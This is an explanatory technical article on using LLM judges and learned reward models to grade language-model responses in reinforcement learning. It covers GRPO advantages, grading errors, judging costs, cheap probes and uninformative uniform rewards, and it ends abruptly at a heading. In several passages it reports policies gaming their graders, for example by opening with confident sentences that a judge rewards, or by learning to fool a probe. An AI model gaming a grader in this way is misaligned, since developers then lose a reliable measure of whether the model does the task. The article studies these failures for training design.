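# Costs and errors of LLM judges and learned reward models as training signals

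## How a grader's score trains a language model

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses to a prompt, a separate grader scores them, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters so that it will write more responses like the high-scoring ones. Developers usually do this after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, describes this stage as central to building models that reason well.

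The model being trained is the policy, and whatever scores its responses is the grader. Some graders are short programs. Others are language models, either reward models, which developers train to return a score, or LLM judges, which are general models prompted to assess a response. Model graders make it possible to train on tasks that no program can check, but critics make three complaints about them. Scoring each response requires money and computing time. The signal is often sparse, meaning that scores arrive rarely, come only at the end of a response, or are the same for every response to a prompt. Model graders also make errors, some of which a policy can learn to exploit.

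### One training step

Much of this research uses an algorithm by the name of group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Suppose the prompt asks for 3/4 − 1/4. The policy picks its words partly at random, so eight attempts give eight different responses. Say that three end in 1/2, one ends in 0.5, and four end in wrong numbers. A grader that makes no mistakes gives 1 to each of the four correct responses and 0 to the rest. GRPO then converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which measures how far the response lies above or below its group:

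$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the group size, which is eight. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1.

The algorithm then updates the model's parameters. For each response, it divides the probability under the current parameters by the probability under the parameters that produced the response, and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It adjusts the parameters to increase the total across responses, which in practice raises the probability of the +1 responses and lowers that of the −1 responses. Two restraints keep the step small. A clipping rule removes any further gain once the ratio has moved past a set margin, and a KL penalty subtracts an amount that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy, usually its own starting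 point. The algorithm then draws new prompts and repeats the process.

In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage. If a response reaches 1/2 after three bad lines, those lines get +1 too, because the grader returned one number for the whole text. *DeepSeekMath* also tries having a separate model score each reasoning step, which requires that model to tell good steps from bad.

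GRPO compares each response with its group mainly to save resources. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so the absolute level of a score hardly matters. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of LLM judges, gives an example of a group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. The mean is 0.675, and the formula turns these rewards into advantages of about +0.47, −0.28 and −2.56. The update therefore makes a response that the judge scored at 0.6 out of 1 less likely, because most of the group scored higher. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

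Real training runs repeat this step thousands of times. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes training a model named R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. At each step, a rule-based grader scored 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million responses over the run. During training, R1-Zero's average first-attempt accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

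### What graders read and return

A rule compares the final answer with an answer key. For mathematics, the DeepSeek team told the policy to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program could find it. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The team also added an equally weighted format reward for putting the reasoning between designated tags. Rules like these take almost no compute, but they require an answer key or test cases.

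A reward model reads the prompt and the response and returns a single number. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the standard objective, the Bradley–Terry loss, which in one line is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x, y^+) - R(x, y^-)\big)$$

where $R$ is the model's score, $x$ the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred response, $y^-$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the rejected one. It constrains only the difference, so a score of 3.2 means nothing on its own.

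The preferences can also come from a model. For R1's helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had another of its models compare each pair of responses four times, randomizing the order of the two responses, and kept only pairs with a clear average margin. It also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the 66,000 pairs. Randomizing the order addresses the known tendency of models to favour one position in the prompt, and balancing the lengths addresses the known risk that a reward model learns to treat longer responses as better.

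An LLM judge produces text, and a program extracts the verdict from it. The verdict may be true or false or a rating, and the judge may write a critique before it, after it, or not at all. Whether the prompt includes a reference answer probably matters more, because the judge can then compare the response with the reference instead of relying on its own knowledge of what a good answer looks like.

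In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained policies on medical questions using judges with and without a reference. The judges rated each response from 1 to 10, and the team rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1. They then tested the policies on held-out prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The policy trained with a reference scored 31.7%, compared with 23.9% for the one trained without.

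The same paper's main proposal is to give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for the particular prompt. The judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if response $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall to avoid. In a made-up example, a rubric grades a response to a parent's question about a feverish child. The response asks the child's age (essential), explains how to take a temperature (optional) and avoids recommending aspirin (pitfall), but does not say when to see a doctor (important). Its reward is (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9) /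 2.9, or about 0.76.

Other versions calculate the reward differently. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines it as the weighted sum, without the division. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), undesirable properties carry negative weights, so a response that has them loses reward. A rule that checks one answer against a key is a special case of a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1.

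Gunjal and colleagues got their strongest results overall by showing the judge all the criteria at once and having it return a single rating, rather than by using a weighted sum. They describe fixed weights as sometimes brittle. In the HealthBench comparison above, a policy trained with the single rating reached 35.9%. Some of that gain may arise because HealthBench also grades by rubric.

### Why a model does the grading

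Rules that compare an answer with a key don't work for many tasks. Two good essays on the same question may hardly share a sentence, and a sound reply to a patient has to be accurate, complete and safe. People can judge such answers, but human grading is slow and expensive. R1-Zero's training needed 512 scores for every update, too many for human graders to keep up with. Developers therefore collect human preferences in advance and use them to train a reward model, which replaces the human graders. Even this takes extensive annotation, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a later generation of the company's models.

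Model graders are also useful where an answer key exists, because a policy can phrase a correct answer in ways a rule's author did not foresee. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of Alibaba models, describes a training stage with more than 20 kinds of task and three kinds of grader. Rules graded tasks such as instruction following and format. For questions with a reference answer, the Qwen team prompted one of its older models to score responses against the reference, partly to avoid rejecting correct answers over their format. A reward model trained on human preferences scored responses that had no reference. According to the report, well-designed rules are highly precise and prevent the policy from exploiting the grader. Gupta and Joshi trust rules less, because a rule is also a program with its own failure modes.

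The DeepSeek team also trusted rules when it trained R1. It kept neural reward models out of reasoning training because it had observed that they are susceptible to reward hacking, or raising the grader's score without doing what the score was meant to measure, during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them would also have taken substantial computing power and complicated the process. The team did use reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking. Practice has since moved further toward model graders. By 2026 DeepSeek was still using rules for easily checked tasks, but for the others *DeepSeek-V4* replaces the scalar reward model with rubric-guided data and a judge, and the policy itself acts as the judge.

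### What counts as a grading error

A grader's errors are judged against the true reward, which is the score a response would get from a grader that measured what the designer wants without error. In the example above, the true reward was 1 for the four responses that ended in 1/2 or 0.5, and 0 for the other four.

If a program that compares characters replaces the perfect grader, it rejects "0.5" because the key contains "1/2", a mismatch that Gupta and Joshi use to introduce the problem. This is a false negative, a good response that the grader rejects. Only three of the eight responses now have a reward of 1. The formula gives those three an advantage of about +1.29 and the other five about −0.77. The response that ended in 0.5 drops from +1 to −0.77, the same as a wrong answer, so the update makes it less likely even though it is correct.

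A false positive is a bad response that the grader accepts. Suppose an LLM judge accepts all four correct responses but also accepts a wrong one that ends in 1, because it opens with a confident sentence. The five accepted responses now get about +0.77 and the other three get −1.29, so training encourages the wrong response as much as the correct ones.

Researchers state both kinds of error as rates. The false-negative rate is the share of good responses that the grader rejects, and the false-positive rate is the share of bad responses that it accepts. Each example above has one error among four responses of the relevant kind, so the rate in that group is 25%. Because the two rates have different denominators, a grader with a low false-positive rate can still accept more wrong answers than right ones when most answers are wrong. If the policy gets 2 of 100 attempts at a hard problem right,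 a false-positive rate of 5% means the grader accepts about five wrong answers and at most two right ones.

Whether a score is an error depends on what the designer wants. If a response contains a subtraction error but reaches the correct answer, 1/2, by luck, a high score is a false positive only if the designer wants valid reasoning as well as the right answer. With a rubric, a judge can also apply every criterion correctly and still give the wrong score, because the criteria don't match what the designer wants.

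The rates don't show which responses the grader gets wrong, and this turns out to be important. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which deliberately added errors to a grader for arithmetic problems, distinguishes random from systematic errors. Errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the response is good, and not on the question or anything else about the response. For example, a grader that reverses one verdict in ten at random makes random errors, and the policy can't change the probability of an error by writing a different response.

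A systematic error depends on some property of the question or the response. The character-matching program rejects "0.5" every time, so the policy can avoid the error by always writing fractions. A misprinted key also causes a systematic error, but one tied to the question. If the key wrongly lists 1/4 as the answer, the program rejects every correct response to that question and accepts 1/4. According to *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, earlier experiments typically simulated bad grading by flipping verdicts at random, and their conclusions largely rest on the assumption that real errors are random too.

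The judge that accepts wrong answers when they open confidently is the more worrying case, because the policy can write that opening on any question, whether or not it can do the subtraction. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. GRPO treats such a response the same as a correct one because it receives only the reward.

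## What grading costs

A grader has to produce a very large number of scores, whether or not they are right. With a rubric, the number of judgments in a training run is

$$N = \text{steps} \times \text{prompts per step} \times \text{responses per prompt} \times \text{criteria per response}$$

Suppose a run uses 32 prompts per step, samples eight responses to each, and judges each response separately on every criterion in a rubric. RaR-Science, a set of science questions that Gunjal and colleagues published with a rubric for each, provides a realistic number of criteria. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 6 to 11 criteria per question in a sample of 1,500 of these questions, with an average of 7.52. At that average, one step takes 32 × 8 × 7.52 judgments, or about 1,925, and 300 steps take about 578,000.

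A judge can make several of these yes-or-no decisions in one call, which can cost much less than making a separate call for each. Xie and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o check 3,000 responses against their full rubrics, with one call per response. This used 4.11 million tokens and cost $14.53, or about half a cent per response. At that rate, scoring all 76,800 responses in the example run would cost about $370. With a separate call for each criterion, GPT-4o would have to read each question and response an average of 7.52 times, and the cost could rise to about $2,800. The texts were short, with the prompt and verdicts together averaging about 1,370 tokens per call.

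Other ways of grading change the last factor in the formula. A judge that compares responses in pairs makes up to k(k − 1)/2 comparisons among k responses, which is 28 for a group of eight. When the model being graded is an agent, which works through a task by using tools, the grader may score every turn. The amount of text per call can grow too. Liu and colleagues point out that if a grader rereads the response from the beginning after each reasoning step, the cost grows roughly with the square of the response's length. For ten steps of 100 tokens each, the grader reads 5,500 tokens instead of 1,000.

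### Building a grader and running it

Much of the cost of grading with a reward model comes before the model is used, and most of that upfront cost can come from producing the labels rather than training the model. For HRM, a reward model that scores individual reasoning steps, Liu and colleagues report 2,457 GPU-hours of data generation and about 120 GPU-hours of training. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor, here an Nvidia A100, running for one hour.) They generated the data by tree search, which explores many continuations of each partial solution.

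Costs vary widely with the method. Liu and colleagues list 14 days on eight A100s for the data behind StepWiser, another grader of reasoning steps, and under $100 for VersaPRM's data. They warn that only some papers report both the hardware and the time, so these figures are examples, not averages. As the policy improves, its responses drift away from the ones the reward model was trained on, so the developer may later have to pay for new labels and retraining.

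An LLM judge needs little or no preparation, but it takes more computation each time it grades. Liu and colleagues compare reward models that output a number directly with generative ones, which write text before giving a verdict. In tests on the same public dataset, the direct model took 18.7 seconds per thousand samples and the generative one took 92.5, about five times as long. In another comparison, the direct model finished a task in under 0.1 seconds, while the generative one took more than 10 because it wrote thousands of tokens first. In a third, a model called CAMEL needed one output token, while RM-R1, which reasons in writing, needed about 900. Token counts exaggerate the gap in time, since both models still have to read the prompt and the response.

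At the first pair of speeds, grading the 76,800 responses in the example would take about 24 minutes with the direct model and two hours with the generative one. Scoring them one at a time, at 10 seconds each, would take 213 hours. That setup is unrealistic, but the calculation shows how much grading time depends on whether the judge writes out its reasoning.

### Money, processor time and waiting

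*RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent with 8 billion parameters to search for information and write long research reports. Its judge was Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model used through a paid API. At each training step, the agent made eight attempts at each of 32 questions. For each question, the judge made one call to write criteria by contrasting the eight attempts, then eight more to score them. That comes to 32 + 256 = 288 calls per step and about 403,000 over the run's 1,400 steps, not counting retries or the calls to score the agent's written reflections on its past attempts.

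Li and colleagues estimate that their judging bill was 60–70% lower than that of DR Tulu, an earlier project whose training setup they adapted. DR Tulu's scoring model was actually cheaper per token of input, at $0.40 per million against $0.50. But its pipeline sent the long attempt to the judge again for every criterion, whereas RubricEM's judge read each attempt once and returned all the scores together. (A separate figure of $369 in the same accounts covers the demonstrations that a stronger model wrote to prepare the agent for reinforcement learning, and has nothing to do with grading.)

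Judging was probably a fairly small part of the run's total cost, even with several hundred thousand calls. The agent's responses could be up to 18,432 tokens long. If all 256 attempts reached that limit, reading them would cost roughly $2.36 per step, or $3,300 over the run, plus the cost of the judge's instructions and output. The run also reserved 10,368 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, which would cost about $20,700 at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour.

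Waiting was a bigger problem. For the main run, Li and colleagues used four machines with eight GPUs each for the first seven days, then two for the remaining 13 because the APIs were limiting throughput. Their shorter 600-step experiments, on two machines throughout, took about eight days each, or 19 minutes per step. The main run averaged 20 minutes per step despite its extra machines in the first week. That is consistent with more GPUs not helping much, although the main run also lost time to hardware failures. The agent used outside services for search as well as judging, so it isn't clear how much of the delay came from the judge.

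*PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) gives a more alarming estimate for training tool-using agents with a score after every turn. A run with 32 prompts and eight attempts at each would need about 1,500 judge calls per step, or roughly six per attempt, and 0.77 million over 500 steps. The paper estimates that this would take about 107 GPU-hours, plus the API bill, and describes a judge as effectively unusable for scoring every turn at any non-trivial scale.

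The 107 hours are an extrapolation. Kim and colleagues use a figure of half a second per call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and at that speed 0.77 million calls made one at a time would take 107 hours. The calls run on OpenAI's servers, so they don't occupy the developer's own GPUs. With 64 calls in progress at a time, the same work would take about 1.7 hours. The team's own experiments used at most 20,000 scores per run, which would take 2.8 hours one call at a time.

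RubricEM is also a counterexample to the stronger claim. Its judge gave each attempt four scores, one each for planning, research, review and the final answer. Over 1,400 steps, it produced about 1.4 million scores, nearly twice the number in Kim and colleagues' estimate. It needed far fewer calls than that because it scored each attempt as a whole after the attempt ended. A developer who needs a score before the agent takes its next turn can't group scores this way.

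### What each saving gives up

Overlapping scoring with generation is the only saving that leaves the judge's workload unchanged. In a simple training loop, the GPUs that generate responses sit idle while the judge works. The trainer can instead send each response to the judge as soon as it is complete, while the policy is still writing the others. If generation takes 60 seconds, scoring 40 and the update 30, the step takes 130 seconds in sequence, but little more than 90 when scoring overlaps almost entirely with generation. If scoring takes 100 seconds, the overlapped step takes about 130, because the update has to wait for the judge to finish. GRPO also can't calculate any advantages for a group until it has all the group's scores, so one slow call can delay the rest.

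A trainer can reduce the waiting further by generating the next batch before the current one has been scored. The policy then learns from responses written by a slightly older version of itself. Li and colleagues generate and score the agent's reflections in the background and apply the resulting update one step late, while the agent is already working on new questions. None of this lowers the bill or helps once an API has reached its limit.

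Putting several criteria into one call reduces the cost of grading. RubricEM keeps up to ten of its evolving criteria from earlier steps, spread over the four stages of an attempt. Scoring each separately would have taken as many as 2,560 calls per step instead of 256. But when criteria share a call, the judge's opinion on one may affect its score on the next. The judge also has to produce a longer answer in the right format, and if a program can't read that answer, every score in it may be lost. Xie and colleagues chose one criterion per call for their generative judge, which makes the format easier but requires more calls. With a capable judge, combining criteria may reduce quality only slightly or not at all, since Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing all the criteria at once.

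The judge could also skip some criteria, since many may have no effect on training under GRPO. If all eight responses meet a criterion, it adds the same amount to every reward and leaves the advantages unchanged. RubricEM uses this idea when it drops evolving criteria that no longer distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, could offer a more formal way to choose criteria. It estimates how difficult each test question is and how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones, so that an examiner can learn most of what matters from a few well-chosen questions.

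Skipping uninformative criteria is difficult because the trainer has to predict which ones they are before the judge checks them. A criterion may also look uninformative only because the policy has learned to meet it. If the judge stops checking whether a response to a medical question mentions dangerous side effects, the policy can start leaving them out without losing reward. Occasionally checking the skipped criteria would catch this, but it would require some additional grading.

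#### Reading a score from inside a model

Xie and colleagues made a much cheaper judge by not having it write anything. As a language model reads text, it computes lists of numbers, called hidden states, that represent the text. A probe is a small classifier that makes predictions from these numbers. The team gave Qwen3-1.7B, an Alibaba model with 1.7 billion parameters, a question, a response and one criterion. They kept the model fixed and trained a linear probe on its hidden state at the last token to predict whether GPT-4o would judge that the response met the criterion. For the probe they used in reinforcement learning, GPT-4o labelled 500 responses, which gave 3,766 verdicts and cost about $2.43.

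They compared this probe with Qwen3-8B, a larger model in the same family, which wrote out a verdict on each criterion. They used each judge to train a copy of the same 4-billion-parameter policy for 800 steps, on eight prompts with four responses each. The probe used 2.33 hours of judge time and the larger model used 24.98, or 10.7 times as much. The larger judge has 4.7 times as many parameters, which probably explains a good part of the gap, and generating text explains at least some of the rest.

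The small probe also appeared to train a better policy than the larger judge. On 100 held-out questions, the policy's rubric score rose from 0.232 before training to 0.643 with the probe and 0.594 with the larger judge. This is weak evidence of an advantage, because the 95% confidence intervals (0.573 to 0.708 and 0.523 to 0.662) overlap heavily. GPT-4o also did the final grading, and the probe had learned to imitate GPT-4o while the larger judge had not. A safer reading is that the probe trained a policy about as good with a tenth of the judge time. Judge accuracy doesn't settle which judge trains the better policy, since a probe on the 8B model agreed with GPT-4o slightly more often than the small probe but trained a worse policy.

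The probe's main drawback is that it agrees less with GPT-4o on material unlike its training data. Xie and colleagues measured agreement by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the criteria that responses meet and those they don't, with 1 as a perfect score. The small probe scored 0.835 on familiar kinds of responses and 0.741 on responses from two other models. In a separate test on medical rubrics, a probe trained only on science questions scored 0.718, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medicine. New labels are cheap enough that this may not matter much if the developer notices the drop. The probe also gives no reasons that could help someone investigate a strange score.

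PAIR scores a response using the policy's internal states, which the policy has already computed while generating it. One classifier uses the hidden states, and a second corrects its score using statistics on attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier parts of the text. Kim and colleagues measured about 0.2 milliseconds per score, compared with roughly 500 milliseconds for a call to the LLM judge. At that rate, their 0.77 million scores would take about two and a half minutes.

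Policies trained with PAIR succeeded on 24.9% of the tool-using tasks in GTA and 45.0% of those in ToolBench, compared with 23.9% and 42.0% for policies trained with the GPT-4o-mini judge. The GTA difference is far smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and the ToolBench difference is about the same size as that variation. PAIR's lead also depended on a step that rewards a turn for scoring above the average of the turns before it. Without that step, its success rates were about 23.0% and 41.5%, slightly below the judge's.

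Using the probe limited how fast the policy could be trained. At higher learning rates, which make each update larger, the probe's scores bunched up at the ends of their range within 100 steps and the policy's task success fell sharply. Kim and colleagues settled on a very low rate, which they describe as slow enough that the policy does not learn to fool the probe within 500 steps. Training more slowly for this reason loses some of the time that the probe saved.

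#### Sending only the hard cases to a strong judge

Liu and colleagues recommend a cascade for large workloads. A cheap reward model scores everything, and an expensive generative judge looks only at cases that are uncertain, important or near the top of the ranking. If the cheap model costs $c$ per response, the judge costs $C$, and a share $p$ of responses goes on to the judge, the average cost is

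$$c + pC$$

At 18.7 seconds per thousand responses for the reward model and 92.5 for the judge, scoring every response with the reward model and sending 20% on to the judge takes 37.2 seconds per thousand, 60% less than using the judge for all of them. The saving disappears once about 80% are sent on. If the judge costs 100 times as much as the reward model, sending on 20% cuts the cost by 79%, and the judge accounts for nearly all of what remains.

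The cascade works only if the reward model's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. A bad response that it accepts with high confidence never reaches the judge, and a policy in training may produce more of those responses over time. In GRPO, if the reward model tends to give 0.7 where the judge would give 0.5, two equally good responses in the same group get different advantages depending on which grader scored them. Sending the whole group to the judge whenever the score for one response is uncertain avoids this mismatch but reduces the saving. Liu and colleagues offer the cascade as practical advice and don't report a training run that tests it.

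### When judging dominates

Papers that propose graders needing less compute tend to present judging as the bottleneck. The experiment by Xie and colleagues allows a fairly direct test, because they report total training time as well as judging time. Training took 11 hours and 12 minutes with the 8B judge and 8 hours and 52 minutes with the probe. Saving 22.6 judge-hours shortened training by only 2 hours and 20 minutes, or about a fifth. The judge-hours add up the time of calls that ran in parallel, and both runs still had to generate responses and update the policy.

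The same figures limit how much time an instant judge could have saved. Everything except judging took between about 6.5 hours, if none of the probe's 2.33 hours overlapped with other work, and nearly 8.9 hours, if all of them did. Assuming that this other work took equally long in both runs, the 8B judge accounted for between 21% and 42% of the training time, even though it was twice the size of the policy and made a separate call for every criterion.

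However, it wrote almost nothing in each call. Generating a token takes compute roughly in proportion to the size of the model, so judging takes a larger share of the compute when the judge reasons at length. If a 4B policy writes a 1,000-token response and an 8B judge writes 900 tokens before each verdict, one call per response takes about 1.8 times as much compute as generating the response. With a separate call for each of 7.52 criteria, judging takes about 13.5 times as much compute as generation and almost certainly makes up most of the computing bill. Longer responses lower these ratios if the judge's output stays the same length.

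With an outside API, the rate limit can matter more than price or computation. If a provider allows 1,000 requests per minute, the 1,925 separate judgments in the example would delay every step by almost two minutes, however many GPUs the developer rents. Grouping the judgments into one call per response reduces them to 256 requests, which take about 15 seconds as long as the provider doesn't also limit the number of tokens.

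## When scores carry too little information

A developer can pay for hundreds of thousands of scores that still give the policy little to learn from. Critics call such a signal sparse, but they use the word for three different problems.

Scores can carry too little information for three reasons. First, success may be rare. If the policy solves a question in only 2% of its attempts, even a perfect grader seldom has anything to reward. Second, when a policy receives a single score for a twenty-paragraph report, a wrong paragraph gets the same credit as the rest. Third, the grader may give eight responses the same score even though some are clearly better than others.

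These problems need different remedies. Easier questions produce more correct answers, but they don't help if the judge gives every answer full marks. A more discriminating judge would help there, but it can't find a correct answer when all eight are wrong.

### Groups that produce no update

In GRPO, rare success and a grader that fails to distinguish between responses can both produce groups in which all the rewards are equal. Each reward then equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, but the formula in Gupta and Joshi adds a small constant to it to avoid division by zero. Such a group affects the update only through the KL penalty.

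For an error-free grader that returns only 0 or 1, the chance of a uniform group depends on the policy's success rate. If each of $G$ attempts succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{uniform}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight attempts, the probability that all get the same score is 85% at $p = 0.02$, under 1% at $p = 0.5$, and 85% again at $p = 0.98$. A question the policy almost always gets right is therefore as uninformative as one it almost always gets wrong. The same question can be useless early in training, useful for a while, and useless again later.

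The average success rate can hide the problem. If the policy solves half the questions 2% of the time and the other half 98% of the time, its average is 50%, but 85% of its groups are still uniform. Larger groups reduce this share slowly. At $p = 0.02$, it falls to 72% with 16 attempts per group and 27% with 64, and the developer has to generate and score all the extra responses.

### Accurate scores that barely differ

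Equal rewards are the extreme case. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, examined rewards that differ, but only slightly. They measure the differences by the reward variance, which for a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[R(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\, y' \sim \pi}\big[(R(x,y) - R(x,y'))^2\big]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two responses drawn independently from the policy. Benchmarks for reward models mostly report accuracy instead, which is the share of response pairs that the model puts in the right order. Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps, and variance ignores whether the order is right.

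In a made-up example, three equally likely responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. A reward model that scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 ranks every pair correctly, but its scores have a variance of about 0.00007. A model that scores them 1, 0 and 0.1 ranks one of the three pairs incorrectly, but its scores have a variance of about 0.2.

Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance under the starting policy makes learning slow, no matter how accurate the reward model is. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance averaged over the training prompts. Dividing $V$ by 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to increases in the true reward as well as in the reward used for training.

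Because language models use the softmax function to produce probabilities, the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, shrinks along with the reward variance. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient can't start small and recover quickly.

A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, a given improvement can take arbitrarily long with a perfectly accurate reward model and happen quickly with an almost completely inaccurate one. The accurate model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to produce, and its scores differ more only for responses the policy almost never produces. The inaccurate model gives a high score to a single very good response and ranks nearly all the others wrongly. A third theorem shows that which of two reward models improves a policy faster can depend on the starting policy,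 because different policies tend to produce different responses.

All three theorems assume infinitely small learning steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. The second and third also assume a policy that stores a separate adjustable number for every possible response, which no language model does. The first theorem gives only a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee that the policy learns fast or learns the right thing.

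GRPO divides each score's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 0.50 and four score 0.51, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as with scores of 0 and 1. This partly offsets the flatness of the scores, but it also gives a difference of 0.01 the same weight as a difference of 1, whether or not the smaller one reflects a real difference in quality.

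Razin and colleagues tested the theory mainly with RLOO, a related algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, though they report that the conclusions also hold for GRPO. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward. They built five reward models from ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own responses rather than a public dataset. A sixth was ArmoRM with its scores compressed but their order unchanged. They put all the rewards on the same scale before comparing them.

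| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Model trained only on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward directly. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy across both kinds of response. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations rest on a handful of reward models, and the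 team built one of them to be accurate with low reward variance, so the negative correlation for accuracy may not hold in general.

The advantage of high variance also fades. With longer training on a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall as the policy began to hack the reward. In a second set of experiments with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest increase in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match.

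For a developer choosing a reward model, the most useful finding may be that it matters which responses are used to measure accuracy. A benchmark built on the dataset's responses would rank the model in the table's second row, with 76.2% accuracy, above the one in the first. Razin and colleagues found that models like this, which are accurate on text from other sources but weak on the policy's own, worked poorly as training signals and tended to cause reward hacking.

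### Judges that give almost everything full marks

An LLM judge can flatten the signal in a simpler way, by handing out the top score. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained a policy to write out its reasoning about a programming problem, which a second, frozen model then turned into code. The reward was

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}v + \tfrac{1}{2}s\,u$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if not, $s$ is a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the reasoning, and $u$, the uplift, is how much more often the second model succeeds with the reasoning than without it.

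Suppose the judge gives the same score $c$ to every response in a group. Let $q$ be the chance that the code passes with a given piece of reasoning, and $q_0$ the chance without any. The expected reward is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1+c)\,q - \tfrac{1}{2}c\,q_0$$

Subtracting the mean in GRPO removes $q_0$, which is the same for the whole group, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+c)$. Only the ranking by $q$ is left, and the tests already supply that, so the judge's score adds no information.

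Han and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to score a policy's reasoning against a rubric, and 573 of the 600 logged scores were the maximum. The policy trained with these scores passed 51.5% of problems across four coding benchmarks, compared with 52.3% when it was trained on test results alone. The pass rate was 54.9% when the scores came from a reward model that the team had trained on pairs of sound and deliberately damaged reasoning.

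A developer can check for this problem before it wastes a training run. Zhang and colleagues' study of LLM judges uses two measures. The tie rate is the share of response pairs within a group that have identical rewards, and the uniformity rate is the share of groups in which all the rewards are identical. Their example is the group described earlier, with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. The eight responses form 28 pairs, and 15 of those pairs have equal rewards, so the tie rate is 53.6%. The group doesn't count toward the uniformity rate because its rewards aren't all identical. A judge can therefore have a low uniformity rate even if it gives most responses in a group the same reward.

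### Throwing out uniform groups

The simplest remedy is to remove the uniform groups, which contribute nothing. Gupta and Joshi report that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does this. Removing these groups adds no information, but it stops them from diluting the signal from the useful ones. If 85% of the groups in a batch of 32 are uniform, only about five carry a signal, and averaging over all 32 makes the update between six and seven times smaller than averaging over those five.

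To fill a batch with useful groups, a trainer has to generate replacements for the others. At a success rate of 2%, filling 32 places takes about 215 groups of eight, so the grader has to score about 1,700 responses instead of 256. Choosing questions of medium difficulty requires fewer responses, but training then leaves out the hardest questions.

Filtering also concentrates the grader's mistakes in the training data. If the policy can't solve a question at all and the grader has a false-positive rate of 5%, about 34% of groups will contain at least one accepted wrong answer. The filter keeps these groups and discards the other 66%, which the grader scored correctly, so the policy's only training signal from that question comes from grading errors.

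### Finer scores

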